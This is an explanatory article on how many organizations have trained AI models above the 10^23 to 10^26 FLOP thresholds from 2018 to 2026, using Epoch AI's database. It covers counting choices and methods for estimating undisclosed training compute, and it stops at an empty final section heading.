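# How many organizations have trained AI models above successive compute thresholds, 2018 to 2026

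## What do these counts measure, and where do the data come from?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that goes into making an AI model. A modern model is a very large collection of numbers, its parameters. Developers train it by feeding it data and nudging the parameters after each batch so that the output gets a little better, many thousands of times over. Almost all of this work consists of multiplying and adding. One such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the sum of all the steps is the model's training compute. (FLOP per second is a different thing, the speed of a chip. FLOP here is always a total.)

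The totals have 23 or more zeros, so researchers write them as powers of ten and call each factor of ten an order of magnitude. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers use for training, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the value that the research institute Epoch AI uses in its cost calculations. One H100 at full speed would need a little over three years for 10^23 FLOP and more than three thousand years for 10^26. Developers finish in months because they run many chips at once. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s over 90 to 165 days. The count for each threshold is the number of developers that have completed and announced at least one training run of that size or larger.

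Epoch AI's compute figure for a model adds up pretraining (the long first phase, on general data) and fine-tuning (the shorter phase that adapts the model to its use), so a light adaptation of someone else's large model still has a large total. The figure excludes experiments and failed attempts. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute for a model's whole development at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run.

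Models are sorted by training compute partly because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) treats compute as the most easily measured of the three drivers of progress, the others being data and better algorithms. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) justifies compute as a proxy for capability by the link between training compute and test scores. The link is loose for any particular pair of models. Algorithms improve, so the same number of FLOP produces a better model each year, and a newer model can even use less compute than an older one. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. A model above a threshold was usually, but not always, a strong one when it was released.

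Training compute is also related to spending, and this relationship may be more useful for a count of organizations. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs grew 2.4 times a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). They estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, counting energy and the value that the hardware lost during training. Buying that hardware would have cost about $800 million. An organization above a high threshold has therefore had access to a lot of capital, its own or a partner's.

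The last reason is that outsiders can often estimate compute even when the developer doesn't disclose it. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Outsiders can still roughly estimate compute from chip numbers or, failing those, test scores.

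### The four thresholds

The thresholds of 10^23, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are round numbers that don't mark any change in how a model works. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. Some US rules have used 10^26, including the AI Diffusion Framework, which *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) takes as its example.

| Threshold (FLOP) | A model that marks it | First reached | Rough cost of a run at the line, at recent prices |
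|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind) | 2017 | $140,000 |
| 10^24 | Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute), 3.8 × 10^24 | probably around the start of 2022, by an earlier model | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 | GPT-4 (OpenAI), 2.1 × 10^25 | March 2023 | $14 million |
| 10^26 | Grok-3 (xAI), 4.6 × 10^26 | February 2025 | $140 million |

The costs in the table are calculated with Epoch AI's formula, not taken from published estimates. The formula divides the total FLOP by the FLOP one chip performs in an hour, then multiplies by the hourly rental price. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, and Epoch AI gives $2 as the usual hourly price, with a range of $1.50 to $3. For prices in that range and utilization of 30% to 50%, 10^23 FLOP costs about $80,000 to $280,000. Costs at higher thresholds rise in proportion to the compute. The first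 organizations to reach a threshold generally paid more for the same amount of compute because their chips were older.

DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, was the first organization to reach 10^23, the lowest of the four thresholds, with the Go-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) reports that these took more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model. At the start of 2018, DeepMind was the only organization in the public record above that threshold. The next model at a similar scale was Google's chatbot Meena in 2020, followed by OpenAI's GPT-3 the same year.

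The date for 10^24 is the least certain of the four. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to the largest models of their day, and it was at about 8 × 10^23 in early 2022. This suggests that a model first crossed 10^24 at around that time, but individual models scatter widely around the trend. Falcon-180B, from Abu Dhabi, is a convenient marker because the public can download it and its training compute is well above 10^24. Many well-known models are closer to the threshold. Meta's Llama 2-70B, from July 2023, comes out at roughly 8 × 10^23 and so belongs only to the 10^23 group.

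In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the first model above 10^25 is GPT-4. Its figure of 2.1 × 10^25 is an outside estimate based on its hardware and training time, and Epoch AI labels it low-precision. The first model above 10^26 is xAI's Grok-3, at more than four times that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training its successor, Grok 4, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, at a training compute of about 5 × 10^26.

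Grok 4's training run was still the largest known in Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary of its findings, but several leading developers publish nothing about their training compute, so larger runs may exist. The 10^23 threshold is one five-thousandth of that run. Passing it was a world record in 2017 and is now within reach of many companies and some university laboratories. Counts at the lower thresholds therefore give some indication of how widely the means of training a large model have spread, but little indication of which developers are at the front.

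### Epoch's database

Nearly all of these figures come from a free public database of AI models kept by Epoch AI, a nonprofit founded in 2021. The database goes back to 1950 and began as the dataset for a paper by Sevilla and colleagues, which listed 123 milestone systems and the compute used to train each. Earlier lists were much smaller; the best known, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez in 2018, had 15 systems.

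The 2022 paper divided the field's history into three eras. Before 2010, the compute of milestone models doubled roughly every 20 months, about the pace of Moore's law. After the arrival of deep learning (neural networks with many layers), it doubled about every six months. In late 2015, starting with the first AlphaGo, companies began launching models with 10 to 100 times the compute of their contemporaries, which the paper treated as a separate trend. The researchers acknowledged that they had chosen the models in this group by intuition, had found a statistical rule to fit those choices only afterwards, and were not confident in the distinction. Epoch now counts every model above 10^23 FLOP as large-scale, which avoids this problem.

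By Epoch AI's own count, the database held 3,545 models on June 13, 2026, and a later copy of the documentation gives 3,731. That later copy reports an organization for 98% of the models but a training compute figure for only 38%, or 1,429 of them, so most entries cannot be used to count models above a threshold. Many of the models without a figure must be far too small to matter here, but not all can be ruled out. When Rahman and colleagues first published the large-scale list in April 2024, it had 81 models with an estimate above 10^23, and they kept a second list of 86 models that might exceed that threshold but had too few details available to tell.

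Epoch AI's database includes a model if it has a learning component, was actually trained, and has reliable documentation. Most new entries come from a weekly automated web search, and staff add others by hand from news, company announcements and conference papers. Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks of release, but minor ones can take months.

The staff have searched harder for large models. Rahman and colleagues checked the top model on every benchmark with more than 100 submissions in the repository Papers With Code, and every model on the sharing site Hugging Face with at least a billion parameters and over 100 downloads. They also searched in 15 languages other than English, of which Chinese was the most productive. Queries on the search engine Baidu for phrases such as "trillion parameter" turned up many models they had not known about.

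To find models above 10^25, Epoch AI started with hardware, reviewing all recent releases from seven companies known to have access to enough chips (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance). It looked at other developers more briefly. To catch lesser-known laboratories, it then checked the leaderboards for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to be above the threshold. This is a sensible way to find large models that people use and test, but it cannot find a model that a company trains and never mentions.

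Epoch publishes the data as a full list and three narrower subsets, and the counts differ noticeably depending on which one is used.

The large-scale subset is the natural choice for counting organizations because its compute threshold is fixed. The notable subset is more selective. It includes models that improved the state of the art, have over a million monthly users or historical significance, cost a great deal to train, or are highly cited, and staff can add others at their discretion. The citation threshold is 5,000 on Epoch AI's page of inclusion criteria but 1,000 on its main database page. The cost threshold is $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. The most expensive is Grok 4, at $490 million, so the threshold is now almost $5 million, many times the price of a run at 10^23.

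The notable subset is less complete at lower thresholds. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23, of which only 156 counted as notable. A count of organizations at 10^23 based on the notable list will therefore miss many, and these will tend to be the less famous ones. The problem mostly disappears near 10^26, where models are expensive enough to qualify as notable on cost alone.

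Epoch AI's frontier subset holds the models that had the most training compute when they were released, but the cutoff differs between its pages. The cutoff is currently the top 10 on the main database page and the top 5 on the page that documents the individual fields. Epoch AI also used the top 5 in its April 2025 wording. The discrepancy doesn't affect counts at fixed thresholds, which don't use the category, but it can mislead anyone who compares "frontier" counts from different dates.

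### Other tallies, same data

Other published counts tend to draw on the same database. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* is probably the chart that most readers see first. It uses Epoch's list of models above 10^23, which the site's staff last retrieved on March 7, 2026. They sorted the models by country, counting each model once for every country where its authors work.

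Kumar and Manning base their forecast on Epoch's notable models. Manning is at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. They project 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, both as 90% intervals. Epoch's own forecast, from a month later, also starts from the notable models, so any differences between the two come from the projection methods, not from separate knowledge of what developers have trained.

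Stanford HAI's 2026 report takes its model counts from a copy of Epoch's notable models dataset dated February 12, 2026, and notes that the dataset is "not a census". It ranks organizations by the number of notable models they released in 2025, with OpenAI at 19, Google at 12 and Alibaba at 11. The ranking uses no compute threshold, so it doesn't show how many organizations have passed 10^25. The charts from Our World in Data and the GovAI forecast also count models rather than organizations.

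When these publications agree with Epoch, that confirms very little, because they would repeat any error in its estimate for a model and omit any model its searches missed. Disagreement is not very informative either, because it often comes from differences in which subset the compilers used and when they copied it. Stanford HAI cautions that its own yearly totals may not match between editions, because Epoch keeps adding old models as well as new ones. An independent check would require a separate list of models and separate estimates of their compute. Three earlier collections, the Akronomicon, Computer Progress and AI Tracker, might have been a starting point, but by 2022 Sevilla and colleagues had already added parts of all three to their own dataset.

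## How does a list of models become a count of organizations?

Epoch AI's database has one row per model. Anyone who wants a count of organizations has to decide which rows qualify, whose they are, and when each organization first appears. The procedure is short:

1. Choose a threshold, such as 10^23 FLOP.
2. Keep the models whose estimated training compute exceeds it, and set aside the unconfirmed models (those that may exceed it but have no usable estimate).
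3. Rewrite the organization names so that each organization has exactly one.
4. Decide who gets credit for a model with several developers.
5. Remove fine-tuned variants, above all those that owe their total to another organization's model.
6. Sort the rest by date. The earliest model from each organization is its first crossing.
7. Count each organization once.

None of this is hard to compute. The judgment lies in the names, the joint models, the fine-tuned models and the dates.

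An organization is above a threshold if its largest model is, so a list of each organization's largest model is enough to count organizations at all four thresholds. Some gaps in the data therefore don't affect the counts. For example, under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the database gives preference to the version of a model family that used the most compute. The missing smaller versions would lower a count of models but not a count of organizations.

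### Five models from 2020 to 2022

Five language models, all among the largest of their time, show how much the counting choices matter. The entries come from an August 2026 copy of Epoch AI's table of models and their training clusters.

| Model | Organization entry | Publication date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Google Brain | January 2020 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
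| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, Nvidia | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| PaLM | Google Research | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 |

All five models exceed 10^23. The entries list six organizations: Google Brain, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, DeepMind and Google Research. But Google Brain and Google Research were groups inside Google, and DeepMind belonged to the same parent company, Alphabet. Counting by corporate parent leaves four: Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. At 10^24 only PaLM remains, so the count is one either way.

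Rahman and colleagues used an intermediate rule. They counted Google DeepMind's models as Google's but kept DeepMind separate for the years before its 2023 merger with Google's AI division. If Google Brain and Google Research are also counted as Google, this rule gives five organizations here.

Epoch AI seems to have changed how it names organizations. An early 2024 edition of its *Epoch Database Guide* aimed to list every system from an organization under one name, and gave the change of "Google Research" to "Google" as an example. *Records*, the current guide to the database's fields, treats Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind as different organizations with similar names, and PaLM is currently listed under "Google Research". Two people who follow Epoch's names in different years could therefore get different totals from the same models.

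*Data Dictionary*, the notes to an outside analysis of Epoch AI's notable models, merges spelling variants and the several names of Meta but deliberately keeps DeepMind and Google DeepMind separate. The stated reason is that Epoch's labels follow the organization as it was at publication, and merging the names would erase real information. This is sensible for a history of laboratories, but it makes a cumulative total rise when two laboratories become one, because Google DeepMind enters as a new organization in December 2023 with Gemini 1.0. The corporate parent seems the better unit for counting how many independent developers have reached a given scale.

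Corporate ownership doesn't always settle whether to count two developers as one. Epoch AI credits the Chinese model GLM-130B to Tsinghua University, the later GLM-4-Plus to the company Zhipu AI, and GLM 4.5 to both. Tsinghua doesn't own Zhipu the way Alphabet owns DeepMind, so how to count them is a matter of judgment. Counting them as two is probably more natural, since each is credited with a large model of its own.

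### Joint models

Megatron-Turing NLG counts for both Microsoft and Nvidia in the totals above. Rahman and colleagues also count a joint model for each of its developers in their ranking of organizations. The alternative is to credit only a lead developer, much as one version of Our World in Data's country chart uses the location of the "primary organization". Under that rule, and with names merged under their parent organizations, the five models give only three organizations.

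The lead-developer rule can also change the date of an organization's first crossing by years. If Microsoft gets sole credit for Megatron-Turing NLG, Nvidia's first model above 10^23 in Epoch AI's table becomes Nemotron-3-8B, from November 2023, a little over two years later. If Nvidia gets sole credit, Microsoft drops out at this threshold because none of its other models in the table has a large enough compute estimate.

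A third possibility is to split the compute between partners, which does not always change the thresholds they pass. Half of Megatron-Turing NLG's compute is 4.3 × 10^23, so each partner would still be above 10^23. But ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a 2021 model from Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory in China, used about 1.0 × 10^24 in total, so after an equal split neither partner would reach 10^24.

The simplest rule gives every organization listed for a model full credit, which avoids guesses about who did what. But Epoch AI's organization field records who created a model, not necessarily who paid for the chips. The entry for BloombergGPT (2.4 × 10^23), a language model for finance, lists Johns Hopkins University alongside Bloomberg. Under full credit, the university counts as having passed 10^23, whatever its part in the training run. Other universities may appear in a list of large developers for the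 same reason, so their entries are worth checking.

### Fine-tuned variants

Epoch AI's totals for fine-tuned models include the compute used to train the base model, so an organization can pass a threshold because of another organization's training run. Epoch AI lists FinGPT-13B, a 2023 model from the University of California, Los Angeles, Columbia University and New York University, with 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP and one chip. An H100 at full speed would need about five years to do that much computation. The figure is almost certainly the compute used to train Meta's Llama 2. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for a language model's training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the units of text that a model reads), which gives 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP for a model with 13 billion parameters and Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens.

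Other rows follow the same pattern. BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, McGill University and the Montreal institute Mila, is listed with exactly the same compute as Meta's OPT-175B. LLaVA-OV-72B, from ByteDance and several Asian universities, is listed with exactly the same compute as Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, the language model inside it. These three rows alone would add at least seven universities and institutes to a count at the 10^23 threshold.

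Variants of an organization's own model distort the count of organizations less. Google built Minerva, Flan-PaLM and U-PaLM on PaLM, and each has its own row at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP or slightly more. These rows add three models above 10^24 but no organizations.

For models above 10^25, Epoch AI doesn't separately count releases that build on a model already above the line, such as the many versions of Llama 3.1-405B. It adopted this rule because discussions of the EU AI Act suggested that regulators would not treat a fine-tuned model separately unless the changes significantly modified its risk. The rule is hard to apply evenly. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 are on the list, even though Epoch AI thinks they probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which is also on it. This doesn't change the organization count, because GPT-4 had already put OpenAI above 10^25.

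When an organization builds on another's model, the fairest test is to subtract the base model's compute where the data allow. Deleting all such models would go too far, because some involved large training runs of their own. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority's ALLaM adapted 70B, for example, has an entry of 1.1 × 10^24, but it started from Llama 2-70B, which Meta trained with 8.1 × 10^23. The difference, about 3 × 10^23, puts the authority above 10^23 but not above 10^24. The data needed for this subtraction are often missing. Epoch AI records a base model for 709 of its 3,731 entries but a separate fine-tuning figure for only 260.

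### Dates

Epoch AI dates a model by its publication, announcement or release. Training ends earlier, sometimes by many months, so an organization is able to train a model above a threshold before the date of its recorded first crossing. When only the month is known, Epoch uses the 15th, and when only the year is known, it uses July 1. Using July 1 doesn't affect yearly counts but can create a false cluster in July on a monthly chart.

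A model's listed date can also be too early. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth as a preview in April 2025, while it was still in training. Epoch AI included it in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, noting that it was still in training and giving a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A strict count of completed runs would leave it out. Meta would still count as having crossed 10^25, since Llama 3.1-405B did so in July 2024.

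Missing compute estimates also delay the recorded date of an organization's first crossing. Epoch AI's table has three entries for the Chinese developer Moonshot between January 2024 and January 2025, none with a compute figure. The first Moonshot model with a figure is Kimi K2, from July 2025, at 3.0 × 10^24. Moonshot therefore seems to cross 10^23 and 10^24 on the same day, though it may well have passed the lower threshold a year or more earlier.

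### Cumulative and active counts

A cumulative count at a given date includes every organization that has crossed the threshold by then, whether or not it still trains large models. An active count includes only the organizations that released a model above the threshold in a particular year. The two counts soon differ, even with five models.

| Year | Active, literal names | Cumulative, literal names | Active, by parent | Cumulative, by parent |
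|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2021 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 2022 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

The cumulative count is the better measure of how widely the ability to train at some scale has spread. It can fall only if someone revises an estimate or a name. The active count is closer to what a regulator would want to know, which is how many developers currently work at that scale.

The start-up Inflection AI shows the difference. It announced Inflection-2 in November 2023, at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so it belongs to every later cumulative count at that threshold. Its only later model in the table is Inflection-2.5, from March 2024. Inflection said that this model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4 would be about 8.4 × 10^24, just under the threshold. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 gives it 1.0 × 10^25, because Epoch assumes it used at least as much compute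 as its weaker predecessor. The cluster table gives 8.0 × 10^24. Inflection therefore counts as active above 10^25 in 2024 by the list's figure but not by the cluster table's.

Meta's status is similarly fragile because Llama 4 Behemoth is its only 2025 model above 10^25 in the table. The two Llama 4 models released alongside the Behemoth preview, Scout and Maverick, have estimates of 4.1 × 10^24 and 2.2 × 10^24.

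Active counts also need much more complete data. A cumulative count needs only one qualifying model per organization, so it doesn't change if the database misses a developer's fifth or tenth. An active count needs one for every year the organization was active. The 2022 row above has only one active organization because PaLM is the only one of the five models from that year, but OpenAI also published models above 10^23 in 2022, including the image generator DALL·E 2.

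### Why models multiply faster than organizations

A new model raises the cumulative count of organizations above a compute threshold only if it is its developer's first model above that threshold. That developer's later models above the threshold add only to the count of models, and the developers most likely to train a large model are those that have already trained one.

By a tally of its rows, Epoch AI's cluster table lists 8 models above 10^23 from 2021 and 21 from 2022, but the number of new organizations fell from seven to five, with names merged by parent. The newcomers in 2021 were AI21 Labs, Naver, Microsoft, Nvidia, Inspur, Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory. In 2022 they were Meta, Amazon, Tsinghua University, Hugging Face and BigScience, a research collaboration of Hugging Face. The 2022 count excludes McGill and Mila, which would otherwise be counted for BlenderBot 3. Google and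 DeepMind produced 12 of that year's 21 models.

A few companies also account for most of the models at higher thresholds. On Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25, 19 are from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Epoch AI has projected from past trends around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. Three or four companies could produce most of those.

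## How is training compute estimated when the developer does not disclose it?

Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. By a tally of that list, the developer stated the total training compute for only one of them, Inflection-2. Epoch AI estimated the total for 24 others and judged the remaining eight to be probably above the threshold, without giving a number. Counts of organizations at the higher thresholds therefore depend mostly on outside estimates and the methods used to make them.

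The three main methods are counting the arithmetic operations that training must have needed, calculating how much arithmetic the chips could have done in the training time, and inferring compute from the model's test scores. In the *Estimation* section of its documentation, Epoch AI prefers counting operations when the details are available, because the hardware method usually requires guessing how efficiently the chips ran. Test scores are used when little is known about the model or its hardware.

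### Counting operations

During training a language model processes each token twice. In the forward pass it computes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. In the backward pass the training software works out how to change each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four FLOP. Together they give the factor of six in Epoch AI's rule of thumb:

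training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The token count includes every pass the developer makes through the data. Meta trained Llama 2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on a single pass through 2 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The formula assumes that every parameter is used in the arithmetic for every token, which isn't always true. For the small translation model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind most language models, Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The formula would give about 9.6 × 10^18. Most of the gap comes from lookup tables, which hold 62 million of the model's 213 million parameters and need almost no arithmetic. In a model the size of Llama 2-70B, these tables hold a tiny share of the parameters, so the formula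 is much more accurate.

Mixture-of-experts models are a bigger exception. They contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The formula should then use only the active parameters, those that a token passes through. Using the full parameter count could make the compute estimate several times too high.

The method needs a parameter count and a token count. Epoch AI has parameter counts for 2,377 of the 3,731 models it tracks, and anyone can count the parameters of a downloadable model. The number of training tokens is harder to get because it can't be determined from the finished model, so the developer has to disclose it.

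### Chips and time

The hardware method needs no information about the model itself:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into training arithmetic. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and large clusters often break down. In *100,000 H100 Clusters*, an analysis from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Nishball (2024) calculated that a new cluster of 100,000 chips would have its first failure from a broken network link after about 26 minutes, even if each link lasted five years on average. If the developer saves progress every 100 steps and each step takes two seconds, one failure can waste up to 229 chip-days of work.

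Llama 2-70B is a good test of the method because Meta published the chip time as well as the token count. Training the model took 1,720,320 hours of Nvidia A100 time. In its notes on the model, Epoch AI multiplies this time by a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilization of 40%, which gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The estimate from counting operations is only 9% higher, and the two would match at a utilization of 43%. Epoch AI's database lists 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is between the two estimates.

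Estimates agree this closely only when developers disclose enough detail. Epoch AI has the chip type for 1,199 of the 3,731 models it tracks, the number of chips for 860, the training time for 558 and the utilization for only 63. It fills the gaps with assumptions. For example, OpenAI said only that training its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization. It also assumed 16-bit arithmetic, because a large company would probably have used that format in 2020. This gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

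The number format matters because chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can in theory do twice as many operations per second in 8-bit format as in 16-bit. Patel and Nishball report that laboratories reach up to 35% utilization in 8-bit and 40% in 16-bit on very large runs, so the same cluster would do about 1.75 times as many FLOP per day in 8-bit. Epoch AI counts operations the same way in every format, so a wrong guess about the format could make the estimate wrong by nearly a factor of two.

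Outsiders sometimes know what a run cost but not how many chips it used. They can divide the cost by the hourly price of one chip to get chip-hours, then convert those to FLOP as before. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 an hour, $30 million buys 15 million H100-hours, which at 40% utilization is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's own estimate is 3.4 × 10^25, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. It estimated Mistral Large's compute in much the same way, using a known training cost and a cloud company's rental price. Cottier and colleagues found that costs based on rental prices are about twice as high, on average, as costs based on hardware depreciation and energy. If a developer reports only depreciation and energy and an outsider divides that figure by a rental price, the compute estimate will be about half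 what it should be.

### GPT-4

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or the hardware used to train it. The estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP relies on second-hand reports, and much of the detail comes from a SemiAnalysis article that soon leaked onto Twitter, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. Patel and Wong (2023) wrote in it that they had gathered their information from many sources.

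Patel and Nishball estimate that the run used about 20,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, on a cluster with a peak speed of 6.28 × 10^18 FLOP per second. That would be 4.9 to 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed, or 1.5 to 2.7 × 10^25 at 30% to 50% utilization. Their own total of 2.15 × 10^25 implies a utilization of 40% to 44%.

The leaked details also allow compute to be estimated by counting operations. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. It is reportedly a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, and each token passes through two of them. The two experts together have 222 billion parameters, for which the formula gives 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Every token also uses some parameters outside the experts. The rounded total leaves room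 for about 50 billion of these, which would raise the estimate to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Using all 1.8 trillion parameters would give 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly seven times too much.

The two results for GPT-4 agree, but this is weaker evidence than the agreement for Llama 2-70B, because Meta published the inputs for that model. The chip numbers and model details for GPT-4 both come from SemiAnalysis, so an error by SemiAnalysis could affect both results. An earlier rumor instead described eight experts of 220 billion parameters each. If two were active at a time, the operation count would be 3.4 × 10^25.

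Still, it is hard to reconcile any of these numbers with a total below 10^25 for GPT-4. If the reported chip count and training duration are right, utilization would have to have been under about 20%, which would be very low for a run of this kind. The claim that GPT-4 exceeded 10^25 seems much more secure than the specific estimate of 2.1 × 10^25.

### Confidence labels

Epoch AI uses three labels to grade the uncertainty of its entries, each representing a 90% interval. The last column of the table shows each interval for a hypothetical estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

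| Label | 90% interval | Typical basis | Interval around 2.1 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3x | The developer reported the compute, or everything needed except utilization | 7.0 × 10^24 to 6.3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | within 10x | Further details are ambiguous, such as the number format | 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | within about 31x | Plausible ranges for unreported chips and training time | 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 |

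Even an estimate labeled Confident has to be at least three times a threshold before its whole interval is above that threshold. For example, the interval for a Confident estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 reaches below 10^25.

Each label covers a model's training compute, parameter count and dataset size together and reflects whichever is least certain, so a model with well-documented compute can get a poor label because nobody knows how much data it was trained on. Each label's interval is also the same for every model. Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative entry, and read literally, that label's interval would put GPT-4's training compute anywhere from below 10^24 to well above 10^26 FLOP. The reported chips and duration imply a much narrower range, so the extra width makes more sense as an allowance for the reports being wrong.

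The list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP uses three grades: high-precision, low-precision and speculative. GPT-4 is graded low-precision. By a tally of the list, 9 models are high-precision, 14 low-precision and 10 speculative, and 8 of the speculative models have no compute figure.

### Inferring compute from test scores

Benchmark imputation starts from models whose training compute is known. For each test, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects), Epoch AI plots their scores against their compute and fits an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid. Scores on most tests stay low for small models, climb over some range of compute and level off near the top. In its simplest form the curve is

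score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log C − b)))

where C is the training compute, log is the base-10 logarithm, b is the point at which a model scores one half and a is how steeply the curve climbs. To estimate the compute of a closed model, Epoch AI reads the curve backwards from its score:

log C = b + (1/a) × ln(score / (1 − score))

It does this for every test with a published score and takes the median, so that one unusually high or low score doesn't determine the result.

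This method works badly for scores near the top of the scale. With invented values of 1.5 for a and 24.5 for b, a score of 80% implies about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 95% implies 2.9 × 10^26, and 97% implies 6.6 × 10^26. Going from 95% to 97% more than doubles the estimate, and a few mislabeled test questions can change the score as much as a larger training run would.

Better algorithms also make estimation harder, because a newer model can get the same score with less compute. Epoch AI tried to limit this problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It then tested the method by hiding one model with known compute at a time and estimating that model's compute from the others (leave-one-out cross-validation).

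| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6x too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1x too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9x too high |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5x too low |
| Llama 3 family left out together: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1x too low |
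| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2x too high |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2x too high |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is decent for a method that uses only test scores, and would be good enough to tell a 10^24 model from a 10^26 one, but it is much less useful close to a threshold. The method placed two of the five models that used less than 10^25 FLOP above that threshold. One was Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, and the other was the middle Llama 3 model.

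Five of the seven errors were overestimates. That is a small sample, but the method should overestimate compute for models that are more efficient than those used to fit the curve, because they reach the same scores with less compute. Most models that need imputation are newer closed ones from leading laboratories, which are likely to be efficient. Epoch AI declined to impute the training compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason.

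Estimates can also be too low, as Epoch AI's listed figure for GPT-4.5 probably is. That figure, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, was apparently imputed from test scores. For a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated the length of the training run and the size of the cluster, the latter partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. Its ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days, with utilization of 30% to 50%, imply between 9 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^26 FLOP. Middle values give about 2.6 × 10^26, four times the listed figure. Epoch AI said it had better evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and duration than about its FLOP total, so the hardware estimate is probably closer. Using its middle value instead of the listed figure would put GPT-4.5 above 10^26 FLOP.

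Test scores can't be used to estimate compute for video generators, because there is no common set of tests for them. Epoch AI judged OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 to be above 10^25 because people preferred their output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25, and because both developers had plenty of chips. This inference is reasonable but can't produce a numerical estimate.

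### Why the methods have weakened since late 2024
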